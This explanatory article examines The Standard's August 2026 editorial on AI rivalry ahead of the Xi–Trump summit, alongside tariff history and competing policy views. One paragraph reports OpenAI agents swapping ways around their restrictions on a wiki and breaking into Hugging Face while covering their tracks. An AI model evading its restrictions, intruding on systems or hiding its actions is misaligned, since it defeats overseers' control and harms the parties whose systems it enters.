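# "Algorithmic brinkmanship": The Standard's August 2026 editorial on AI and the Xi–Trump summit

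## What the editorial of 11 August 2026 said, and what it responded to

On 11 August 2026 The Standard, a free English-language daily in Hong Kong, published a short editorial on artificial intelligence (AI) and US-China relations, headlined "Algorithmic brinkmanship: AI security and open-source friction ahead of the Xi-Trump summit". Chinese President Xi Jinping planned to visit US President Donald Trump in Washington on 24 September. The editorial argued that AI had replaced tariffs as the main field of rivalry between the two countries, and that the summit would test whether their governments could agree on basic limits.

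The United States and China build most of the world's frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and both governments see them as a source of military and economic power. Trump began raising tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018. Since October 2022 the US government has also used export controls to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. By 2026 the dispute also covered who may use the models, who may copy them, and what damage they could do to another country's computer networks.

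The editorial has seven paragraphs and a little over 400 words, and it seems to have drawn no published reply or reprint. It is worth reading closely because it briefly covers most of that summer's argument about AI and the summit.

### The newspaper

Aw Boon Haw, the businessman behind Tiger Balm, founded the paper in 1949 to give Chinese people an English-language voice in British-ruled Hong Kong. It has been free since 2007. Its parent, the listed company Sing Tao News Corporation, also publishes the Chinese-language Sing Tao Daily and Headline Daily.

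Control of the parent changed hands in 2021. The Standard's *Kaisa scion takes major Sing Tao stake for 370m* reported that the then chairman, Charles Ho, had sold 28 per cent of the company to Kwok Hiu-ting, whose father chairs Kaisa, a mainland Chinese property developer. According to Sing Tao News Corporation's *2025 Annual Report*, she and Karson Choi, whose family business makes toys, each held 14.20 per cent at the end of 2025. Kwok is chief executive, and her father and Choi co-chair the board. Choi and one of the company's independent directors sit on the National Committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the main advisory body to China's leadership.

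The Standard's editorial line is pro-Beijing. For example, the full headline of a January editorial, *Geopolitical energy war* (2026), refers to "US aggression" in Venezuela and Iran. That editorial is credited to "The Standard Stands" instead of a named author. The August piece also ran in the editorial section without a byline, so it is best read as the paper's own position.

Press freedom in Hong Kong and The Standard's readership also help in interpreting the editorial. Hong Kong's journalists work under a national security law, and Hong Kong Watch (2026), a campaign group, notes that the city ranks 140th of 180 in Reporters Without Borders' press freedom index, down from 34th in 2010. More than half of the paper's online readers live overseas, according to Sing Tao News Corporation's *Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026), and the company describes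 its core readers as young professionals, executives, business leaders and overseas investors. An editorial for those readers has some reason to sound like a business briefing, and this one mostly does.

### The ten months before

- 30 October 2025: Trump and Xi meet in Busan, South Korea, and agree a trade truce. It pauses tariff increases and Chinese restrictions on the export of rare earths, a group of metals that electronics and weapons makers need.
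- Late April 2026: DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, releases its V4 model. Days later China's planning agency blocks the American company Meta from buying Manus, a Chinese-founded maker of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) that had moved to Singapore. On 30 April the US communications regulator tightens its rules for electronics-testing laboratories in mainland China and Hong Kong.
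- 13–15 May 2026: Trump visits Beijing, the first US president to do so in nine years. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) gives the visit's slogan as "a constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability".
- July 2026: The Chinese company Moonshot AI releases its model Kimi K3.
- 1–4 August 2026: American and international outlets publish a run of stories on cheap Chinese models and on Chinese worries about American ones.
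- 24 September 2026: The planned date of the Washington summit.

The news stories of early August explain much about the editorial. The Hoover Institution (2026), a research centre at Stanford University, collected that week's headlines. On 1 August the Wall Street Journal wrote about a race to build an American alternative to cheap Chinese AI. On 4 August Rest of World, a technology magazine, asked why Silicon Valley "is divided over China's powerful, cheap AI models". The same day Reuters reported that the Trump administration was drafting a ban on Chinese data-centre devices, and Bloomberg reported that China was "getting more anxious" about Mythos. Anthropic, an American company, restricts access to its Mythos models because they are very good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

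The editorial's two main subjects, the American split over Chinese models and the Chinese fear of American ones, were both reported in the week before it was published. The editorial cites no sources and contains no figures.

### The argument, step by step

The Standard opens with its biggest claim, that AI has "definitively eclipsed" tariffs as the central arena of competition between the two powers. Nothing in the next six paragraphs supports it. The editorial gives no tariff rate, does not mention the truce and never compares the two disputes.

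Others had made much the same prediction in the spring. A Beijing fund manager, quoted in Semafor's *AI tensions loom over Trump-Xi meeting*, thought AI was "the only thing worth monitoring" at the May summit. That summit dealt mainly with trade deals, according to the summary of a TIME article in the Maxwell School's *Yingyi Ma Cited in TIME Article on the Trump-Xi Summit and AI* (2026). Asia Times (2026) then reported that the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property would top the September agenda. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) notes that the leaders ended up extending the trade truce by two months. The editorial's claim was a reasonable guess in August, but "definitively" was too strong, because much the same prediction had already proved wrong in May.

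The editorial then says that the rivalry began with chips and has "expanded into software ecosystems, model deployment, and intelligence security". A software ecosystem is the set of models and tools that programmers build on, and deployment means putting a model to work in real products. The editorial does not define "intelligence security", which could mean protecting AI systems from theft or protecting a country from spying that uses them. The general idea was already familiar. In an article for the University of Technology Sydney before the May summit, Zhang (2026) had interpreted the DeepSeek, Manus and laboratory decisions of late April as moves in a contest to control the next generation of AI ecosystems.

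The writer then turns to Washington and describes a rift between "national security hawks" and the American technology industry over what the editorial calls Chinese open-source models. "Open-weight" is the more exact term. A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions, that its developer sets through training and that determine how it responds. When a company publishes the weights, anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and adapt it. Strictly open-source software also comes with everything needed to rebuild it, but most companies that release weights don't release their training data.

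In the editorial's account of this rift, technology executives argue that a blanket ban would make American programmers less productive, raise the cost of inference (running a model, as opposed to training it) and cut US firms off from work going on elsewhere. Security strategists worry that a Chinese model might contain hidden weaknesses that spread to every product built on it, that it might send information about its users back to its maker (the "telemetry" risk), and that American companies might come to depend on technology that a rival country owns. The editorial presents both cases fairly and does not choose between them, at least in these paragraphs. It does not name any executive, strategist or official. It also states that officials were pushing to "restrict or ban the enterprise adoption" of Chinese models. The device ban that Reuters had just reported does not account for this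 statement, because it concerned hardware, and the editorial offers no other basis for it.

The editorial names only two model families, GLM and Qwen, which comes from the Chinese technology group Alibaba. It describes both as "deeply embedded" in programmers' work but does not mention that GLM's developer is Zhipu AI, which the US Commerce Department put on its Entity List in January 2025. Trade in American goods and technology with the foreign organisations on that list requires a licence. Including this would have made the American dilemma much more concrete. The editorial also does not mention Kimi K3, which was then only weeks old.

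The state-run China Daily had already made the point about Chinese models in American products. Its editorial of 30 March, *AI and data governance not zero-sum game* (2026), described Chinese models as "quietly becoming part of the foundational architecture" of new applications in Silicon Valley and mocked the idea that the United States could wall off its own technology. The Standard says something similar about Qwen and GLM, but it also presents the American security objection and attributes the case against a ban to American executives.

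The fifth paragraph turns to Beijing and goes well beyond the news it seems to rest on. It says Chinese cybersecurity authorities have assessed that American AI systems "are being integrated into offensive cyber operations" against China's critical infrastructure. About a week earlier, The Standard had summarized the Bloomberg report on Mythos, writing that Chinese officials believed such models "could potentially be used as offensive weapons" and wanted to know why Anthropic had denied China access for normal purposes. The editorial turns this worry about what a model could do into an official finding about what Americans are already doing. The writer may have had another source, perhaps a statement from a Chinese agency, but the editorial doesn't identify one or mention Mythos.

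The paragraph then explains why Beijing is worried. AI agents and large language models can automate the search for software flaws, write "zero-day exploits" and adapt an intrusion as it proceeds. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's maker, who has therefore had zero days to fix it when an attacker first uses it. Finding one has traditionally taken scarce human skill, so a model that finds them easily changes what a government can attempt and what it has to fear.

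The writer concludes from these two halves that "mutual paranoia" is complicating the summit, and that both countries see advanced AI as offence-dominant, meaning that attacking is easier or cheaper than defending. But the editorial describes only China's government as afraid of attack. The American fears in it concern supply chains, data and dependence. It doesn't mention Chinese hacking of American networks, although the Hoover Institution's list for 4 August includes a report that a congressional inquiry had found Chinese telecoms firms keeping "footholds in US networks". A reader in Washington would probably notice that omission first, though it is unsurprising given the paper's politics and the conditions its journalists work under.

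The same paragraph sets out what each side wanted from the summit. Beijing wanted assurances against AI-driven cyber operations, while Washington wanted to limit Chinese access to advanced hardware and to "restrict foreign data harvesting". The last phrase may refer to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, since the paper's earlier news item mentioned American concern that Chinese companies were using US models to train their own. It could equally mean Chinese apps collecting Americans' personal data. The two complaints would need quite different remedies, and distillation was an ongoing dispute that the editorial never mentions by name.

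The editorial closes by recommending "formal, bilateral protocols on AI cyber operations and model safety", which it says lasting stability requires. It warns that a summit that produced only more sanctions and bans would "miss a vital window". The editorial does not describe what such a protocol would contain. One paragraph earlier, it calls verifiable restraint (a promise not to do something, with a way for the other side to check) "extraordinarily difficult", and it does not explain how a protocol would overcome that difficulty. Before the May summit, The Standard's *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks* had already reported experts' calls for a hotline that the two governments could use in an AI crisis, which is a more modest and more specific proposal than a protocol on cyber operations.

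The recommendation also uses the phrase "strategic stability", which had been part of the slogan in May. The phrase comes from nuclear strategy, where it describes a situation in which neither side would gain by striking first. If AI does make attack easier than defence in cyberspace, that condition is missing, and the writer is asking diplomats to create it by agreement.

### Whether "brinkmanship" is the right word

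The word "brinkmanship" appears only in the editorial's headline. The American politician Adlai Stevenson coined it in 1956 to criticise Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, who had described going to the brink of war as a necessary skill. In strategy it means deliberately raising a danger that both sides share, hoping the other side will give way first. The usual illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses.

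The logic depends more on risk than on any intention to cause a disaster. Suppose a government would lose 1 unit by giving way and 100 units in a catastrophe. If it expects its rival to hold firm, it does better to give way once the risk of catastrophe exceeds 1 in 100. Each side therefore tries to raise the risk above what the other can tolerate while keeping it within its own limit. The main hazard is that neither side fully controls how fast the risk rises.

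The Standard describes a shared danger, but nobody in the editorial deliberately increases it to extract a concession. Washington worries about dependence and Beijing about intrusion, and the writer fears an unintended slide in which competition will "devolve" and AI will "outstrip diplomatic control". The situation is closer to what international relations scholars call a security dilemma, in which each country's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe, even if neither wants a fight.

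The news that the editorial drew on contained something closer to a threat. According to The Standard's earlier summary of the Bloomberg report, Beijing had no immediate plans to act against American AI developers but was preparing countermeasures in case Washington moved against Chinese ones. These might include sanctions or putting American AI companies on China's own restricted list. Even that is ordinary deterrence, because a government can impose or lift sanctions as it likes, and they do not create a danger that neither side can control.

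The choice of word affects the remedy. A government that raises the danger on purpose already knows about it, and will stop when it wins, loses or decides that the prize is not worth the risk. Two governments that frighten each other unintentionally can be helped by reassurance, rules and a way to check that the other side follows them. The editorial's text, unlike its headline, describes this second situation, and the protocols in its last paragraph would suit it.

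## Four views of how the United States and China should handle AI

The editorial recommended protocols, which were one of several courses open to the two governments in 2026. President Trump wanted no joint limits on AI. Chinese officials wanted humans to keep control of the technology and Washington to lift its restrictions. Some analysts thought the quarrel was mostly about something other than AI. Hardly any of them were replying to The Standard, and some wrote before it did, but how sensible its recommendation looks depends largely on which of them is right.

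### Agree limits

The Standard wanted limits mainly because it feared that AI was advancing faster than diplomacy. Other supporters of limits gave reasons that the editorial left out. In May, Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) identified two interests that the countries share, which are stopping the other from using AI tools against them and preventing a rogue system from getting loose. Some evidence for the second worry soon emerged. As Imran Khalid recounts in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026), a swarm of OpenAI's agents turned a disused German software wiki into a message board that spring, posting about 18,000 times and swapping ways around their restrictions. Later, nearly 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and covered their tracks. Khalid stresses that no Chinese model,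 laboratory or engineer had any part in either incident, which suggests that a country could win the race with China and still have this problem.

The military argument is also that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, the government that owned the network might have only minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked. Security experts in both countries have proposed red lines around nuclear systems, human control over serious cyberattacks and a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, according to *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. These proposals are much closer to a draft protocol than anything in the editorial.

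*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the UN Security Council on 23 September to begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He proposed following these with ways for governments to verify each other's commitments, and then a global alert system.

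Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, had made a narrower proposal on 13 May, the day before Trump and Xi met in Beijing. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) noted that frontier models, including Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had already found software flaws that experts had missed for decades. He expected Chinese models to catch up soon. Someone can misuse a model built in one country to cause a catastrophe in any other, so each government is exposed to models it doesn't control. Neither can contain the worst cases alone, which gives even rivals a reason to talk about them.

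Singer wanted the talks to begin with testing. Carmakers crash-test a car before they sell it, but neither country has a standard equivalent for AI. AI is also harder to test, because developers keep updating their models and users keep discovering new abilities in them. American and Chinese experts could compare how they organise red teams, which try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the fault. They would not share the prompts they use to make models reveal sensitive data, or any specialist knowledge, for instance in biology, that might increase the danger. Singer wanted the AI companies to advise the American side, partly to prevent such leaks, but warned that companies have interests of their own.

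The failure of the first official US-China dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in 2024, shaped this proposal. The Biden administration brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, but China sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Singer thought 2026 was a better time because China had begun to invest more in AI safety. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said its results were similar to his company's. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* cites another sign of change, a Chinese technical advisory committee's realistic assessment of the weaknesses of Chinese models.

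Singer asks for much less than the editorial. He wants the two governments to talk, mostly about how to test models, while The Standard wants formal protocols covering what they do to each other in cyberspace. Singer doesn't ask either government to give up any cyber operations. He would also refuse any deal in which Washington eased chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, and he considers a general relaxation of the AI competition neither realistic nor desirable. The Standard hopes to steady the whole relationship and leave economic containment behind. Singer's smaller request has a practical advantage because two governments can compare testing methods without trusting each other much, since neither has promised anything the other would need to check.

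### Stay ahead and accept no joint limits

Trump gave his main reason in Ireland on 13 September, when a reporter asked whether the AI industry should slow down or accept regulation. He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He also thought winning would help to deal with the risks, according to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026). He acknowledged that some guardrails were possible but named none.

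Over the next eleven days Trump became more emphatic. On 14 September he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, as ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reported. He added that only China was happy about the campaign against AI. A week later he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology, in a speech covered by Borenstein's *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (2026). On the morning of the summit he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "our guardrail is the DOJ", the Department of Justice. Presumably he meant that prosecutors can deal with misuse under existing law.

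There is a serious argument for Trump's position, though he rarely spells it out. AI will determine much of a country's economic and military strength, and America's lead is small. Earlier in 2026 the US Commerce Department put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. If both countries paused development for six months, the American lead would still be eight months, but if China secretly carried on, it would shrink to two. Somebody who cares only about the lead therefore has nothing to gain from a pause and could lose most of it. Supporters of a pause can answer that it would improve safety, but Trump does not believe there is much danger.

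Others in this camp take the risks more seriously and reach a similar conclusion. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, accepted the need for "some guardrails" but said that losing the edge to China "would be a national security threat". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, in an essay quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, called a Chinese victory "the single greatest risk of AI". David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, replied to the American executives who wanted government to slow things down. He wrote that they set the pace themselves, so they could simply agree not to build superintelligence.

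If leading in AI matters this much, so does stopping China from gaining the lead by buying or copying technology. This is the security case for export controls on chips, which AI companies need in large numbers to train and run their models. When Trump decided in late 2025 to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a powerful chip though not its best, security hawks objected that the sales could strengthen Chinese AI. Officials have since considered stopping Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely in other countries' data centres.

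The same reasoning applies to American models. In September 2026 the US government accused six Chinese companies of copying American AI products through distillation, "likely with Chinese government awareness". China denies such accusations. If distillation works as well as American officials fear, Chinese companies can use every powerful model they can query to help them catch up, and chip controls alone will not protect the American lead. Some hawks would also stop American companies from using Chinese models, because of the dependence and hidden weaknesses that the editorial lists.

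Some people who want America to win do not want to hold China back. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a strategy paper from the consultancy American Global Strategies, argues that attempts to slow China are likely to be counterproductive and that the winner will be whichever power innovates and spreads its technology fastest. The Trump administration leans partly this way. Its AI adviser Sriram Krishnan, quoted in Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, said the aim was for American models on American hardware to process as many tokens as possible around the world. (Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so their number roughly measures use.) If the world ran on American systems, Washington would also have leverage over how others use AI, and on this view selling some chips abroad can be part of winning.

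A country can refuse joint limits on AI and still talk to its rival. In the week of the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. A notification system doesn't slow either country down, so even a firm believer in the race can support one.

### Beijing's public position

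Xi took a different tone beside Trump at the White House on 24 September, saying that the two countries had the ability and the duty to keep AI "always under human control". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) interpreted this as some openness to setting boundaries. Xinhua, China's state news agency, covered the AI part of the talks in a separate report, *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). In it, Xi accepts that the countries are competitors but wants them to continue their dialogue, discuss risks and benefits, and prevent misuse together.

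He also asked them to use their respective strengths "rather than guarding against each other". This is a mild version of China's long-standing criticism of American export controls, and Roytburg lists looser chip controls among Xi's main requests that week. State media can be much blunter. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) quotes a 2025 article from Xinhua's website that described American restrictions as an attempt to strangle China's industrial development. The article also claimed that DeepSeek had shattered the "illusion" that chip controls could hold Chinese AI back.

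The other part of China's official message is shared access. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Beijing presents it to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of leaving a few American companies in charge. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council in September that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". The statement was Pakistan's, but it expresses the Chinese argument well. If a government restricts chips in the name of safety, poorer countries may reasonably suspect that it is protecting its own companies.

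*Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, an opinion article by Edemilson Paraná in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review (2026), connects the demand for access with the demand for safety. Paraná argues that American restrictions push China towards self-reliance, and that after each Chinese advance Washington concludes that it needs stronger restrictions and faster development. Paraná likens this to a security dilemma and proposes regular dialogue about incidents, cyber risks and the decisions that humans must keep for themselves. On this account, the restrictions are one cause of the danger, so it makes little sense to discuss safety without discussing chips. That may help to explain the talks in Geneva, where the American delegation thought the Chinese one had come to talk about the wrong subject.

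Beijing can also point to its record at home. China has rules on AI algorithms and training data and requires labels on AI-generated content, while Trump has dismissed calls for new federal rules. An American might object that some Chinese rules serve censorship as well as safety, but they still make it easier for Xi to present China as the responsible party.

The editorial's complaint about "unilateral economic containment" is consistent with all this. Its request for formal protocols goes further than Xi did in public. His statements, as reported by Xinhua, offer continued dialogue but make no commitment on cyber operations. Chinese academics have also been cautious. A Fudan University commentary on the May summit valued sustained dialogue and a shared understanding of "bottom lines" above any immediate breakthrough.

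### Look for the cause somewhere else

On the day the editorial appeared, Andy Browne, the China editor of the news site Semafor, published a column about the same summit with a very different emphasis. *The US and China are driven by their own insecurities* (Browne, 2026) began with the news that Washington had just added humanoid robots, robot dogs and robot lawn mowers to its list of banned Chinese technology, and that Beijing had promised to retaliate. The debate over Chinese AI models was "simmering in the background". Browne didn't expect any of this to derail the summit, partly because the governments had been through it before. Bessent called the method "escalate to de-escalate".

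Browne thought the deeper cause was insecurity at home in both countries. Americans feared that Chinese technology would overtake theirs. Kimi K3 had shocked the administration because it matched the best American models in some ways at a fraction of the price. American executives were touring Chinese factories, including one that finishes an electric car every 76 seconds. Ryan Hass, who advised President Obama on China, said Washington had exaggerated the strength of the Soviet Union and Japan in the past and was now treating China as "10-feet-tall". He thought this had led to growing fatalism and a policy that swung from one extreme to the other.

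China's fears were economic. It was still dealing with a property collapse, and its debt had passed 300 per cent of GDP. Logan Wright, the author of a book on the Chinese economy, guessed that growth was no more than 1 per cent and perhaps zero. Beijing had good reason to project confidence abroad while it worried at home, and that confidence made Americans more anxious. AI gives each country something to fear, but on Browne's account they would probably find something else to fear without it.

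He predicted that the leaders would most likely extend the trade truce, announce a few modest commercial deals and make "some incremental progress on AI safety".

The May summit had given him some grounds for this. Before it, Laurel Rapp and Max Yoeli wrote in Chatham House's *Trump–Xi summit will be about managing US–China rivalry, not resolving it* (2026) that Washington's concrete aims were a steady supply of rare earths, a board to manage trade in non-sensitive goods, and Chinese purchases. On AI, officials wanted only a communication channel. Both leaders wanted calm. Trump faced inflation, an unpopular war with Iran and midterm elections, and China had set its lowest growth target since 1991. Afterwards, CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* described the discussion of AI and chips as surprisingly muted, even though Nvidia's chief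 executive had joined the American delegation at the last minute.

Other critics accept that AI matters but doubt that the two countries are in the same race. Rapley (2026) argues in *America and China are stuck in different AI races* that the United States is running sprints while China runs a marathon. The Trump administration and the largest American technology companies care about who reaches superintelligence first. China still lags, and AI that accelerates its own development, which Amodei fears, doesn't look imminent there. So although Beijing takes many AI risks more seriously than Washington does, it sees a runaway system as an American problem and thinks Americans are free to stop if they fear what they are building. On this view, an American proposal that both countries slow down would fail even if China had no wish to win.

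Liu and Widder go further and question the idea of a race itself. They compared how the US government, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries discussed DeepSeek after its R1 model appeared in January 2025, and found that people drew opposite conclusions from the same Nvidia chips. American officials took the chips as evidence that export controls leaked and needed tightening, while Chinese state media took them as evidence that the blockade had failed. Chinese engineers online noticed that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software, and American Reddit users discussed Nvidia's share price. Liu and Widder argue that officials use talk of a race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite the resulting data centres and controls as proof that the race is real.

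Paraná makes the related point that if each side assumes any restraint will let the other pull ahead, speeding up becomes the rational choice for both, whether or not the assumption was true to begin with. Alvin Wang Graylin, a guest on the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, rejects the assumption. He calls the belief that China would win if America slowed down one of the biggest misunderstandings about AI in the two countries.

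These critics doubt the editorial's starting point, that AI is the central contest and the summit should be judged by how it handles AI, but they make separate arguments. Browne could be right about domestic insecurity even if the race is real, and Liu and Widder could be right about the race even if AI does dominate the relationship.

### Where the views part

The most basic disagreement is over how much tariffs matter. The editorial says AI has become more important than tariffs, while Browne expected the truce to remain the summit's main business. If he was right, a summit that did little about AI might still have succeeded at what the leaders cared about most.

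People divide along different lines over the risk of open-weight models. American hawks see Chinese models inside American products as a danger, while Beijing sees sharing AI as a service to the world.

The Standard's main cyber concern was American attacks on Chinese infrastructure, while Singer worried about misuse by anyone with a powerful model and Khalid about AI agents that act on their own. If the United States and China promised to limit their own cyber operations, that would address the first concern far better than the other two.

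The last disagreement is about whether each country could check that the other was keeping to a limit. If they can't, the arithmetic of the six-month pause supports Trump's position, and a conversation like Singer's may be the most the two countries can safely have. Reliable checks would make the editorial's protocols much easier to defend, even to someone who mainly wants to keep America ahead.

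## Whether AI has overtaken tariffs as the main dispute

Before The Standard claimed that AI had "eclipsed" tariffs as the main area of US–China rivalry, Quartz, an American business news site, had published a version of the claim in 2025, and CGTN, China's state broadcaster for foreign audiences, had published another in May 2026.

Whether AI has overtaken tariffs as the "central arena" depends on whether that means the subject the two leaders spend the most time discussing, the one they reach the most agreements about, or the one that does the most damage to each country. AI was arguably the main topic of discussion in September. Almost everything the governments agreed in 2026 concerned trade. The damage is harder to compare, because tariffs cost money immediately, while chip controls mostly deprive China of computing power it would have had later.

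### Tariffs from 2025 to the Supreme Court ruling

A tariff is a tax that importers pay on goods entering the country. In February 2025 Trump declared an emergency over fentanyl, a synthetic opioid often made from Chinese chemicals, and used it to put a 10 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. He doubled it in March. In April he added a "reciprocal" tariff, supposedly a response to other countries' trade barriers, and China retaliated each time he raised it. Within about a week the two American tariffs came to 145 per cent, and China's had reached 125 per cent. An American shop importing a $100 lamp from China would have owed another $145 in tax, so many orders were no longer worth placing.

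That April China also took a more selective measure, requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, and American factories soon ran short. Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week in May because it didn't have enough magnets. The two governments then cut their reciprocal tariffs to 10 per cent, at first for 90 days.

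This calmer period nearly ended in the autumn. In late September the US Commerce Department extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms already on its lists. China answered in October with much wider controls on rare earths, and Trump threatened another 100 per cent tariff. The truce that he and Xi agreed in Busan on 30 October undid most of this. China paused the new controls for a year and the United States suspended its ownership rule, according to Supply Chain Dive, a trade publication. Washington also halved the fentanyl tariff. According to Manufacturing Dive, Trump and his trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said Chinese goods would still face tariffs totalling 47 per cent. NPR's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) cites an analysis for Congress that puts the tariffs of Trump's two terms at an average of 39 per cent. The two figures probably cover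 different tariffs.

On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the fentanyl and reciprocal tariffs. Trump had imposed them under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency. The court held, by six votes to three, that this does not include the power to tax them. The tariffs from Trump's first term survived because they rest on Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs once an investigation has found unfair trade practices.

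Trump replaced the lost tariffs with a 10 per cent tariff under Section 122 of the same act. This could only be a stopgap, because Section 122 tariffs end after 150 days, in this case in late July, unless Congress extends them.

| Date | What changed | US tariffs on Chinese goods added since January 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February–March 2025 | Fentanyl tariff starts at 10% and doubles | 20% |
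| April 2025 | Reciprocal tariff climbs to 125% | 145% |
| May 2025 | Reciprocal tariff drops to 10% | 30% |
| November 2025 | Fentanyl tariff drops to 10% | 20% |
| February 2026 | Court strikes down both; stopgap begins | 10% |

In March the administration opened two new Section 301 investigations, intended to lead to a longer-term replacement. Huld (2026), in *The Xi-Trump Summit*, expected each to produce a 10 per cent duty, which would bring the added tariffs back to the truce level of 20 per cent. Bessent thought China would accept the old rates "as long as they don't go higher", and China's Commerce Ministry said much the same in more diplomatic language.

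By the summer of 2026, a fight over a 145 per cent tariff had become a fairly cooperative discussion about how to return to 20 per cent. AI became a more prominent dispute partly because the conflict over tariffs had eased.

### What the leaders talked about

AI was a minor subject in Beijing in May. Greer confirmed afterwards that the two sides had not discussed chip export controls, as Huld notes.

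By September the editorial's prediction looked much more plausible. Ten days before the Washington summit, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) put AI at the top of the leaders' agenda because of fears that it could cause a catastrophe. The Business Times led its report of the White House talks with AI and treated trade as one of several "long-standing feuds" that lingered. Someone who read only that week's headlines could easily have concluded that The Standard was right.

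The officials' schedules suggest that trade ranked above AI. Trade negotiators from both countries met for four days in New York and Washington just before the leaders did. Xi then announced a new trade arrangement and called it good news for industries and people in both countries, according to Yonhap's *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026). He also talked about AI, but the result he announced was on trade.

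Trade came first again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at least in public. Trump opened the meeting by praising the Board of Trade, a new joint body, for bringing "greater balance to a very lopsided relationship". He also said the two countries had split their tariffs fairly (Renshaw and Singh, 2026, *Trump says Board of Trade has brought 'greater balance' to US-China ties*). His other opening topics were American farmers, Iran's nuclear programme and oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). He and Xi discussed advanced AI in private, but the whole meeting lasted about an hour.

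Trade was therefore a major subject at all three meetings, and AI at two. This evidence is weak, because opening remarks are a poor guide to what leaders say in private. It still counts against the word "eclipsed", because Trump kept returning to tariffs and farm sales long after August.

### What they agreed on trade

The May summit produced a list of purchases and two new institutions. The White House said China would buy 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion of American farm goods a year from 2026 to 2028, in addition to the 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year it had promised in Busan. China also renewed the export licences of more than 400 American beef plants. A Board of Trade would handle goods that neither side considered sensitive, and a Board of Investment would discuss investment. The leaders did not extend the truce, which was due to expire on 10 November.

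The two governments' accounts differ in part. China's Commerce Ministry confirmed that farm trade would grow but did not confirm the $17 billion figure. It also announced an agreement in principle to cut tariffs on equal amounts of each other's goods. China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit* points out that the White House fact sheet didn't mention the cuts. Greer suggested in an interview that the two sides had not agreed on them.

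By September both governments supported the tariff cuts and had published lists of about $30 billion of goods in each direction. Chan and Leung (2026), in *US and China release reciprocal $30 billion product lists for tariff cuts*, counted 1,619 American items and 77 categories of Chinese goods. Farm goods such as corn, wheat, dairy and meat dominate the American list, which also includes timber, medical equipment and personal care products. The Chinese categories include fireworks, tableware, footballs and Christmas ornaments. The lists leave out chips, electric vehicles and batteries.

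The White House published its lists without giving the new rates, according to CNA's *White House releases list of products US, China could tax less* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry said that about 90 per cent of the products on each side would drop to the "most-favoured-nation" rate, the ordinary tariff a country charges most of its trading partners. Its statement was carried by a state-run news site, in 环球网's *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果* (2026). Both countries would make the cuts at the same time, once each had completed its own legal procedures.

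In 2024 the United States imported about $440 billion of goods from China and exported about $144 billion of goods to it. On those figures, the deal covers a modest share of US imports from China, roughly 7 per cent, but about a fifth of Chinese imports from the United States.

China also agreed to buy American coal in 2027 and 2028. The Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the White House put the amount at 10 million tonnes or more, but it is not entirely clear whether this was a yearly figure. It probably was, because The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026) equates the purchase with about 2 per cent of China's annual coal imports, which are around 500 million tonnes.

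The two sides extended the truce by only two months, to 10 January 2027. The Commerce Ministry said this would give them time to review how well the arrangement was working, and that it hoped high-level talks before the end of the year would produce a further extension.

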